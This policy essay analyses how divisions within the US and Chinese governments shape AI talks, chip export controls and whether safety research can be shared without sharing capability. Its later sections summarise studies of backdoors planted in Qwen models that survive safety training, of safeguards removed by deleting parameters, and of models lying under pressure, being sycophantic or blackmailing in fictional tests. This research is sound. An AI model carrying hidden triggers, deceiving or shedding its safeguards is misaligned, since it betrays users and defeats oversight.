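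The claim that China has no interest in general intelligence is out of date for its leading companies. It is still mostly right about the government's official goals, though weaker than it was. Some engineers at Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that an existential threat looked distant because they were still trying to catch up. Engineers who plan to catch up first and worry later are in a race, even if their government's five-year plan leaves out general intelligence.

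### How to tell the two accounts apart

The unitary-actor and factional accounts can each explain almost any decision afterwards, because an analyst can find a goal the decision served or a group that wanted it. Testing the accounts therefore requires making predictions from each before the decision is made.

| What to watch | If each country is a single racer | If each country is divided | Evidence by early December 2026 |
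|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese purchases of American chips | They rise once Beijing thinks general intelligence is near | Rationing continues while domestic chipmakers have influence | Few orders for the H200, even as official warnings grew stronger |
| US chip policy after a change of president | It stays the same unless China has changed | It follows the new advisers and their allies in industry | Controls under Biden, H200 sales under Trump, then tighter limits on rented chips |
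| Response to a rival's breakthrough | Government and companies both work to match it | Companies respond only where they see a market | Beijing pushed companies to match Mythos |
| Control of computing power | The state gathers it into one programme | It stays with competing companies | No such programme in China by the spring, according to Transformer |

The response to Mythos supports treating a state as a single actor, but American chip policy suggests a divided one. The lack of a central computing programme is weaker evidence of division, because a unified government might also choose not to have one if it thought competing companies would make faster progress.

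China's purchases of American chips are probably the most useful thing to watch. Beijing has reason to buy them if it wants general intelligence soon, and to refuse them if it wants independence later. If it came to believe that self-improving AI was a year or two away, still had permission to buy the H200, and kept rationing it while Chinese laboratories asked for more, that would be hard to explain as the choice of a single actor racing for superintelligence. If Beijing instead overruled Chinese chipmakers and orders suddenly surged, that would suggest that China can act as one when its leaders think they are running out of time.

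## How divisions within each government limit what can be agreed

Trump and Xi can reach an understanding in one meeting, but officials, legislators and companies have to carry it out, and some of them can block it. Both leaders know this before they meet, so divisions at home affect what they offer as well as whether an agreement is carried out.

### Bargaining at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) compared a national leader to someone playing at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at the first, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the second. A sensible move at one table can be a disaster at the other. Allison had already described bargaining inside a government. Putnam's *two-level game* connects it with the bargaining between governments, because each government must satisfy both the other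 side and its own factions.

Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision that a deal needs to take effect. A Senate vote is one example, but a ministry can also refuse to enforce a rule, and a company can refuse to hand over its records, so authoritarian governments face ratification too. A government's *win-set* is the range of deals its factions would accept. The two countries can agree only on a deal that falls within both win-sets.

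Possible deals range from no sharing to joint development. Between those, from least to most sharing, are common terms for AI risks, notices of serious accidents, methods for running safety tests, and techniques for containing a model. Suppose China wants at least accident notices and the White House would accept anything up to containment techniques. Any deal in that range is possible. If Congress then passes a law that allows nothing beyond common terms, no deal is left, even though neither China nor the White House has changed its position.

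If Congress passed a milder law that set the cap at 3, the two sides could still agree on anything from 2 to 3. If they split the difference, they would settle at 2.5 instead of the 3 they would have reached without the law, so a White House that wanted to share little might welcome it. Negotiators have long used this tactic. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, Putnam recounts, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The tactic is risky because neither side knows the other's exact minimum. In the example, lowering the cap from 2 to 1.9 would rule out the only remaining deal.

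If the two presidents agreed on 4 and Congress imposed its cap a month later, the United States would break its promise even though its president wanted to keep it. Putnam calls this *involuntary defection*, as opposed to *voluntary defection*, in which a government could keep its promise but chooses not to. An example of involuntary defection comes from the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, when American negotiators agreed to abolish a way of valuing imports called the "American Selling Price" and Congress then failed to ratify the change.

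The two kinds of defection need different remedies. Inspections can deter a government from training a forbidden model in secret, but they can't help a president whose legislature has cut off the money needed to carry out the deal. The other side has to judge before signing whether the president can carry it out. It may also struggle to tell afterwards which kind of defection has occurred, because a government that wants to escape a deal can blame its legislature.

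### Who decides which chips China can buy

The Trump administration has been divided over chip exports since at least the summer of 2025. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported that the administration had moved to block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in the spring and then promised to approve them, while White House and Commerce Department officials debated whether to replace Biden's worldwide export rule. Republican senators also disagreed. John Kennedy suspected that company executives had talked the president into a mistake, while Todd Young worried that blocking the H20 could help Chinese companies.

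In December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200. The next month, Commerce published a rule under which it would consider applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, counting both the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Commerce approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, even though the Pentagon has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

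Although their sale was approved, few of these chips seem to have reached China. Nvidia says it made "limited shipments" and stopped them in November.

By then the departments were fighting over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms and has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect it of diverting some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. On 13 November Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to add the company to an export control list, but "Commerce has the pen" (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

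People familiar with the discussions told Axios that Commerce Secretary Lutnick resisted listing Megaspeed because it could raise trade tensions with China, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. If so, he was protecting the friendly relations with Xi that Trump wanted, though resisting the listing also happened to serve Nvidia's interest. His department has denied another part of the story, in which Bessent confronted him about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room.

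Three days after Bessent's complaint, Commerce issued its rule on remote access. Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. That threshold is low because training a frontier model can take many thousands of chips. Owners of existing data centres may also need permission if they later rent that much power to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally repeals Biden's worldwide rule, about 18 months after the administration promised to replace it.

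In its announcement, BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this unprecedented and saw a possible breakdown in coordination between agencies, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

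Congress had been pressing for such a step. The House passed a bill on remote access in January, and senators are considering proposals on tracking chips and reviewing licences, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). After the Megaspeed story broke, members of both parties demanded records or testimony. Lutnick reportedly agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. The House bill had not become law when the rule came out, but the prospect of a tougher law or a hostile hearing can give officials reason to act first.

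### Why the rule came just before the summit

Commerce released the rule on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The timing may reflect who was winning in Washington. Bessent had pushed for action for months, with support from Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and he got his way hours before he left for Asia, according to the L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). His opponents had just lost an important ally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned that month after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the former executive of spying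 for China, which Beijing denies. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, thinks the controversy over Huang drove the rule.

The administration may also have wanted to put pressure on Xi. The L.A. Times reported that the rule strengthened Bessent's position before his talks with Chinese officials. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought Bessent was signalling that work on AI risks would not weaken chip controls.

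The evidence for division is stronger. The dispute was long and public, and the department that issued the rule disowned it. When asked about the dispute that Monday, Trump said there were "two different views", one that the United States should avoid insulting China and the other that it should "do what you have to do", and that neither was wrong. That sounds more like a president letting his advisers fight than one carrying out a plan. According to The Straits Times, Bessent played down his differences with Lutnick on 20 November and said that everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions", but he had just won the dispute and had good reason to be gracious.

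A divided administration could still have used the rule as pressure. Trump could presumably have delayed it for a week, so he at least accepted its effect on the summit.

Events in January may provide better evidence. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, and the US-China trade truce is due to expire that month. If the administration softened the rule in exchange for a longer truce, the rule would look like leverage, even though US officials say export controls aren't up for negotiation. If it changed the rule mainly to satisfy Congress, the domestic explanation would look more plausible.

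### A legal cap on working with China

Congress has already imposed a limit on space research similar to the cap in the worked example. Since 2011, a clause in the annual spending laws, known as the Wolf Amendment after the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises it. NASA can also proceed if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology or information that matters to national or economic security.

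The clause has also covered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which now helps write American AI policy. In May 2011 the office spent about $3,500 to take part in talks with Chinese officials. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the office had broken the law. So even when a president claims the power to hold talks, officials may worry that attending them is illegal.

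Cautious officials can also apply a ban more broadly than its wording requires. In 2013 NASA staff refused to let Chinese scientists attend a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California. Wolf objected that his clause did not cover multinational meetings, and NASA reversed the decision.

The cap has not stopped all exchange, and one exception is relevant to AI. In 2021 NASA and China's space agency exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft to reduce the risk of a collision. Each side needed the other's data to protect its own equipment, and the data revealed little about the design of either side's spacecraft.

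A similar clause for AI would probably do more damage. Officials could seldom certify that a safety test or an account of an escaped agent posed "no risk" of revealing anything useful. Recent versions of the Wolf Amendment also require officials to notify Congress and the FBI 30 days in advance, and an agency under that rule could not warn anyone about an attack in progress. The amendment does not restrict multilateral work, so a comparable law would push AI cooperation towards larger international bodies. That would suit Beijing better than Trump, because Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel.

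### Who wants what in Beijing

Chinese agencies have different responsibilities for AI, so they probably seek different things from the United States. The last column below is an inference from each agency's responsibilities, because none publishes its negotiating position.

| Who | Main concern in AI | What they might want from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Controlling online content and public AI services | Common safety standards, without foreign scrutiny of censorship |
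| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Building up Chinese industry and putting AI into factories | Technical standards that suit Chinese manufacturers |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic plans and investment in computing | Nothing that increases dependence on American suppliers |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State-funded research | Access to foreign research and scientists |
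| Foreign ministry | China's standing and its say in international rules | Visible talks between equals, with a role for the UN |
| Commerce ministry | Trade, and responses to US controls | Relief from chip restrictions |
| State security, police and armed forces | Secrecy, domestic control and military strength | Information about American systems in return for very little |
| Provinces and cities | Local growth and investment | Few new duties for local companies |
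| AI companies | Customers, chips and skilled staff | Useful methods, without exposing their own |

Of these bodies, the cyberspace regulator can speak with more authority than an ordinary ministry because it is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs. The list leaves out the ministries that run schools, hospitals and other services in which China wants to use AI.

These goals conflict most clearly over foreign chips. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Two months later the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. The companies had been planning large orders.

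The H200 licences suggest that there was still demand in 2026. Nvidia and AMD probably would not have applied to sell 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties if none of those companies had shown interest, though sellers have reason to seek permission to sell more than their customers have promised to buy. But in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders".

Investors also expected Washington's new rule to hurt Chinese laboratories and help Chinese chipmakers. On 17 November, the day after the rule, shares in MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5% and those in Z.ai by 6.8%, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). These prices reflect what outsiders thought the firms' interests were and don't show what the firms said to the government.

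Hardly anyone outside China can see that second part. Foreigners don't know which companies asked for H200s, which ministry objected, or whether Xi took any interest. The American quarrel over Megaspeed became public through a television interview, leaks to reporters and letters from Congress, and China has no equivalent of the congressional letters. When the L.A. Times asked Chinese officials whether they expected progress in the AI talks, they wouldn't say.

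China's government could be divided despite this silence. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard told the newspaper that China has "a much clearer vision" than the United States of what it wants from the AI contest. She may be right, but a government that hides its internal disputes will appear to have a clear vision even if it doesn't.

The difference in openness also affects the bargaining. Beijing can read in the newspapers how far Bessent could go before Congress objected. Washington can't check a Chinese negotiator's claim that the security services would never accept a proposal. He may be telling the truth, or he may be using the Panama tactic and exaggerating opposition at home to win concessions.

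### When division helps

When the leaders of the big industrial democracies met in Bonn in 1978, the United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, and the West Germans complained about how much oil the United States imported. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of national output, President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan pledged to aim for 7% growth. The three governments carried out nearly everything they had promised.

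Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government at the 1978 Bonn summit already wanted what the other governments were demanding. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured economic stimulus and "let himself be pushed" into it. American negotiators occasionally invited foreign governments to press them harder to cut oil imports. If each government had been united behind its opening position, the summit would probably have failed.

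Putnam illustrates the logic with percentages, which can be adapted to AI. Suppose 100 people in Washington have a say on two possible deals with China, one to exchange accident notices and one to exchange test methods. If 45 people would accept only the notices, 45 only the test methods, and 10 either, each deal has a majority of 55, so China can choose the one it prefers. If 90 people would accept only the notices and 10 would accept either, all 100 support the notices but only 10 support the test methods. Washington is more united in the second case, but it can offer only one deal instead of two.

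Domestic division can help a deal only when the factions want different things. In other disputes, Putnam writes, everybody at home wants the same thing but disagrees about how much to risk for it. Hawks then threaten to block a deal for giving too much away, and nobody threatens to block it for giving too little. Most of the American argument about sharing with China looks like this second kind of dispute. Few members of Congress would reject an AI agreement because it gave Beijing too little information about American tests, so division in Washington will usually reduce what the president can offer.

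On chips, some factions have more in common with groups in the other country than with their rivals at home. Nvidia and the Chinese laboratories both want more chip sales to China, while American hawks and Chinese chipmakers both benefit from fewer. SMIC's shareholders, for example, gained from Bessent's victory. Foreign pressure can therefore strengthen the wrong faction, as American restrictions may have done in Beijing.

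Division can also keep some contact going when leaders are hostile. Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety that their governments would not sign. Companies can publish safety methods without asking a foreign ministry, and Hugging Face used Z.ai's model after the July attack without waiting for the two governments to hold talks. A single department can also maintain contact during a dispute. Bessent planned to meet Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen to discuss AI safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency line, days after pushing through a rule that Beijing condemned.

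These channels are good for passing on knowledge but can't bind anyone who isn't taking part. Scientists can agree that no AI should copy itself without permission, but they can't stop a company from building one that does. Governments can also close the channels. Chinese researchers may need permission to travel, and Congress can attach conditions to American research money. Publicity makes such restrictions more likely. Putnam notes that once an issue becomes political, it tends to attract people who care less about losing a deal, which is one reason diplomats prefer secrecy.

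### What each leader can promise

At the end of the Bonn summit, Carter said each leader had been "careful not to promise more than he can deliver". Trump and Xi can promise an incident channel because each can order officials to staff it. They can promise much less about exchanging test methods, which agencies and companies hold, and a promise to slow AI development would depend on laboratories, legislators and courts. An agreement that doesn't need a Senate vote is easier to make, but also easier for the next president to drop.

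The trade truce shows how hard it is to tell whether a government has broken a promise. According to The Business Times, the two governments had a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. US officials complained repeatedly that shipments of rare earth magnets were slower and smaller than they had expected. Then Washington issued its November rule, which China's foreign ministry said went against the two sides' understandings.

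The American breach, if it was one, was voluntary in Putnam's sense, because the administration wrote the rule and Trump could have stopped it. The White House could claim that Congress would otherwise have passed something harsher, but it did not have to act that week. The Chinese shortfall is harder to judge, because Beijing may have held back magnets to keep its leverage, or the officials who issue export licences may have been slow. An AI agreement would face the same uncertainty whenever an accident notice arrived late, so the two governments should agree in advance how to ask about a delay before treating it as bad faith.

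Division also makes each government's actions weaker evidence of what its leader wants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before 16 November Beijing saw a 50% chance that Trump wanted to put pressure on it, and that if he did, there was an 80% chance of a rule like this one before the summit. In a united government, such a rule might appear only 10% of the time when the president didn't want pressure. Seeing the rule should then raise Beijing's estimate that he wanted pressure to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. In a government where rival departments might produce the rule 60% of the time even when he didn't want pressure, the estimate should rise to only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. A hostile act or a friendly offer by one American department is therefore weak evidence of what the president wants.

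Some people in China see Washington as divided. Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributed the US chip rule partly to "departmental power struggles", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. In the same report, China's foreign ministry treated the rule as an act of the United States. A ministry has to respond to what another government does, whatever its officials think of the reasons.

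American officials have a harder task, because they see only the results of disputes within the Chinese government. They can still look for repeated action by several agencies, which is better evidence of a settled view across the government and army than a statement by one ministry or an article in one party journal.

The choice of negotiators matters for the same reasons. The Treasury leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and Bessent's victory over Lutnick suggests he can get his way at home, which makes his promises more credible. But CAISI, the centre that tests models for the US government, belongs to Lutnick's Commerce Department, whose staff know the best practices Bessent has offered to exchange far better than his own staff do. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng runs economic policy, but an agreement on accident notices would also have to involve the cyberspace regulator and the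 security services. If the talks cover military AI, they need officers from both armed forces.

If every agency has a seat and sets its country's position on the issue it cares about most, the other side usually can't accept the resulting package. Putnam cites the Law of the Sea talks, where the Pentagon cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. A small group that can settle disputes within its own government would do better, with separate technical meetings for the people who run the tests and investigate the accidents.

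Chips are the hardest subject to keep out of safety talks. Remler expects Chinese officials to raise export controls whatever the Americans say, because the controls are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. Combining chips and safety in one package could widen what Beijing would accept, much as combining oil and economic stimulus did for governments at Bonn. But it would probably narrow what Washington would accept, because every opponent of chip sales would have a reason to oppose accident notices too. With Congress investigating the H200 licences, an incident channel has a better chance if nobody in either capital can say it was traded for chips.

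## Whether safety knowledge can be shared without sharing capability

Congress would have less reason to oppose sharing if the United States could help China make its AI safer without making it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues looked at how far this is possible for different kinds of technical work, starting from four risks a country takes when it works with a rival.

Joint safety research may advance AI capabilities everywhere, which is unwelcome to a country that wanted the gain for itself or thought nobody should have it. It may also help the rival in particular, because the country that is behind can learn what the leader already knows. Some projects expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, estimating how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks. A hostile partner may also use the project to do harm, perhaps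 by hiding a backdoor in shared software or using shared computers for other purposes.

### Sixteen ratings

Bucknall and colleagues rated each risk in four areas. *Verification methods* are ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used. *Protocols* are written procedures and good practice, including companies' safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. *Infrastructure* is the software and computers that safety researchers use. *Evaluations* are tests of what models can do and how they behave.

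| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Gives a hostile partner an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

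Verification gets low risk ratings because it confirms or refutes a claim that someone has already made. It might only confirm that a model learned from a dataset its developer had named, whereas finding out what data the model learned from would reveal something new. The two sides can also agree in advance on what inspectors will see, as countries did under the Open Skies Treaty when they flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The risk is somewhat higher in the last two columns because an inspector may notice how a data centre protects itself, and a partner could build a flaw into a verification tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people to find such flaws.

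Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. The two countries have a fair amount of common ground to draw on. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the comparison of American and Chinese documents mentioned earlier, found at least moderate overlap on every major risk it tracked except privacy. But it uses documents collected in April 2024, and Trump has since rescinded the Biden order that supplied much of the American material.

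But a protocol that contains nothing new may not make a rival much safer either. Bucknall and colleagues rate only the risks and leave the benefits to later research. Such a protocol is useful when a developer knows what to do but hasn't done it, or when both countries need a common standard, such as what counts as an incident. It won't help a laboratory that doesn't know how to contain its agents.

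The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, who did not count past leaks or give a rule for when a minimal risk becomes a moderate one. One of the two lead authors works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so he has a professional interest in cooperation. An American security official might well rate some of these risks higher than moderate.

The areas are also broad. "Evaluations" includes tests for biased answers and tests for help with biological weapons. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could count as protocols or evaluations, depending on how much detail officials go into.

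### How a safety method became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety research that also made AI more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, wanted to teach a system a goal that people can recognise but can't easily write down. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking, about 900 times, which clip looked more like a backflip.

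The method has three steps. A person compares two outputs and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give each output a score. The main model then trains to produce outputs that score highly. If outputs A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the reward model usually predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

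Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices.

The formula trains a model to give the answers people prefer, whether or not they have anything to do with safety. The model learns to refuse requests for bomb instructions if people prefer refusals, and it learns to produce working code and clear summaries if they prefer those. OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in its 2022 InstructGPT research, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, though it didn't know more than GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

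The method also made some models less capable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that InstructGPT did worse on some public language tests after this training, a loss that researchers call an "alignment tax". In another early study, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capability, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion gained some. The method may therefore most benefit the largest models, which are the ones that worry governments most.

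A government official who reviewed this research in 2017 would have seen a simulated robot doing backflips and probably approved the research for sharing. If an American laboratory had kept the method secret and then explained it to a Chinese laboratory in 2021, purely to help it train models to refuse dangerous requests, the explanation would have given away much of how to build a commercial chatbot. In fact the researchers had published the method, so Chinese firms could read about it at the same time as everyone else.

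### Methods with little effect on capability

Some safety methods seem to give away much less capability when shared. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) pointed to techniques that had made models markedly harder to attack without necessarily making them more capable.

Another candidate is activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs instead of retraining it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for three steering methods on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using a test that pressures models to lie. The best method raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2%. The title claims that the model stays coherent, but a coherent model may still reason less well than before. Steering teaches the model no new facts or skills, so a rival that adopted it would probably gain little capability,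 though it might gain some sales.

Canale's own experiment is the clearest example of safety knowledge that can be shared without sharing capability. He planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in models of five sizes from Alibaba's Qwen family. When he used the known trigger, between 128 and 256 training examples were enough to remove the behaviour. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Telling a rival the trigger would therefore make its model much safer without making it more capable. The experiment also supports Bucknall and colleagues' worry about hostile partners, since a backdoor in a jointly trained model could survive ordinary safety training.

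Canale also cites a study in which researchers disabled a model's safeguards by removing about 3% of its parameters, with no significant loss of usefulness. If safeguards and abilities are partly separate inside a model, it may be possible to share knowledge about safeguards without sharing knowledge about abilities. But anyone who learns exactly how a safeguard works may also learn how to remove it. The main danger of sharing such methods is that a rival could learn to defeat American safeguards, even if its own models got no better.

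### What happens to safety as models improve

Ren and colleagues asked whether common safety tests measure anything other than capability. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, and this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

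Scores on about half the safety tests largely tracked capability. The correlation was 82% for a test of moral knowledge, 81% for one about common misconceptions and 79% for one about how well answers match people's preferences. On other tests, more capable models did worse. The correlation was between −28% and −43% for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and −67% for avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

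These correlations don't measure how much capability someone gives away by sharing a safety method. Taller children tend to read better because they are older, but teaching a child to read doesn't make her taller. Similarly, more capable models may score better on a safety test even if a method that raises the safety score doesn't raise capability. To find out whether it does, researchers have to apply the method to a model and measure its safety and capability before and after, as they did with RLHF.

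The correlations suggest that sharing could make more difference on tests where safety doesn't improve automatically with capability, because a rival needs separate knowledge to improve on them. Where safety does improve automatically, a rival will get the improvement anyway as its models advance, and research aimed at the test may amount to capability research.

Most recent studies find that more capable models do not reliably behave better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared 27 models and found a correlation of −60% between the computing power used in training and honesty under pressure, although the larger models knew more facts. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relation between how highly users rated models and how safely they behaved (a correlation of about 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1). *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models' answers about human rights in people's lives. GPT-6.1-sol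 scored more than a point higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on capability but only slightly higher on avoiding harm, which suggests that the American lead in capability does not automatically bring safety.

Some apparent improvements in safety come from how researchers measure it. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested how well models plan tasks for robots. Among 18 open-source models, the share of safe plans rose with model size about 45% as fast as the share of workable plans, and the models' tendency to avoid danger rose only 17% as fast. Larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked.

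The relation can also change within a model family and between generations. In *SafeRBench* (2025), larger DeepSeek and Qwen models were safer, but above a certain size, their tendency to be helpful could undo some of the gain. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash, but in the next generation Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash. Google may have changed its training, though the study could not confirm that.

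These results need some caution because they come from few models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) at first found a strong trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. More capable models also seemed worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, but that correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. The tests also have flaws, and on one of them a program that called everything unsafe would have scored higher than five of the 21 models.

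Wang and colleagues found that models of similar capability differed in safety depending on who had developed them. Some developers may know things about safety that others don't. Or they may care more about it, in which case sharing methods with the others would achieve less.

Canale found that how much more correction a model needs as it grows also depends on the risk. For a model ten times larger, the computing power needed to correct risky stated preferences about tripled, while the amount needed to correct false answers hardly changed. The result for sycophancy was unclear. The models he tested had at most 72 billion parameters, and he makes no claim about frontier models.

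Together, these studies give little support to the idea that safety and capability are the same thing. A laboratory can probably learn a good deal about honesty, sycophancy and resistance to misuse without learning how to build a stronger model.

### Tests for biological and cyber danger

This separation breaks down for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, because these tests measure capability and score it in reverse. Ren and colleagues included a public set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, on which a model counts as safer when it knows less. The correlation between safety scores on these questions and capability ranged from −81% to −88%.

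The questions in a safety test help a rival measure its progress and also reveal what the tester knows and fears. Suppose a government tests whether a model would help an amateur with a biological weapon. Questions about textbook facts are of little use, because the amateur could look up the answers. The useful questions are about the steps where amateurs usually fail, and writing them requires knowing those steps and the right answers. A rival that reads the test learns where the government's experts see the obstacles, and the answer key could help someone overcome them. The pass mark shows how much help the government will tolerate. Even a missing topic may reveal something the experts have overlooked.

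Similarly, a realistic cyber test that imitates a country's power companies or banks reveals which systems the government worries about and perhaps how well they are defended.

Testers also have to get the best performance out of a model, because a poor result may only mean that they prompted it badly. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and later went into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Such techniques help anyone who uses the model, including people who want to misuse it.

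Americans and Chinese can at least discuss the subject. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman, who has taken part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, described cyberattacks and biological threats as shared concerns. Exchanging tests would be a much bigger step, but there are several ways to share part of a test.

The simplest approach is to share the testing method and keep the questions secret. Testers could explain how to compare people who have the model's help with people who don't, how to keep questions out of training data, and how hard to try to get a model to do something before concluding that it can't, though advice on that last point would have to stay general. Each country would then write its own questions. The United States and China both have plenty of biologists and security researchers, so the method may well provide most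 of the benefit. But neither country could tell whether the other's test was harder or easier than its own, so their results would not be comparable.

A sealed test could let one side test the other's model without either handing over its questions or its model. One side supplies the questions, the other supplies the model, and both go into a computer that neither can inspect and that releases only a score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such a system can keep test data private. This would be harder between rivals, because both would have to trust the computer, and one of them may have made its chips. The tester would also learn from the score how capable the model is, which its owner may want to hide, especially if the model is unreleased or military.

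Testers can also ask harmless questions that models with dangerous knowledge tend to answer well. Sharing these questions reveals less, but a model could answer them well and be no help with a weapon, or answer them badly and still be able to help.

The two countries could start with research that doesn't involve dangerous abilities. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in tests for false or biased answers and in tests of the systems that monitor AI agents. They also think international cooperation would be especially useful for testing models in several languages. An American laboratory that checks its safeguards mostly in English could learn from Chinese testers where those safeguards fail in Chinese, without either side having to reveal anything about pathogens.

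### What secrecy still protects

Much safety research is already public, and American and Chinese researchers write some of it together. Z.ai and Concordia AI published their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) in November. *DeepSight* (2026) offers a public toolkit for testing AI safety and results for 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk. No model came first on more than two of these risks, so any laboratory that used the toolkit could find something to learn from another.

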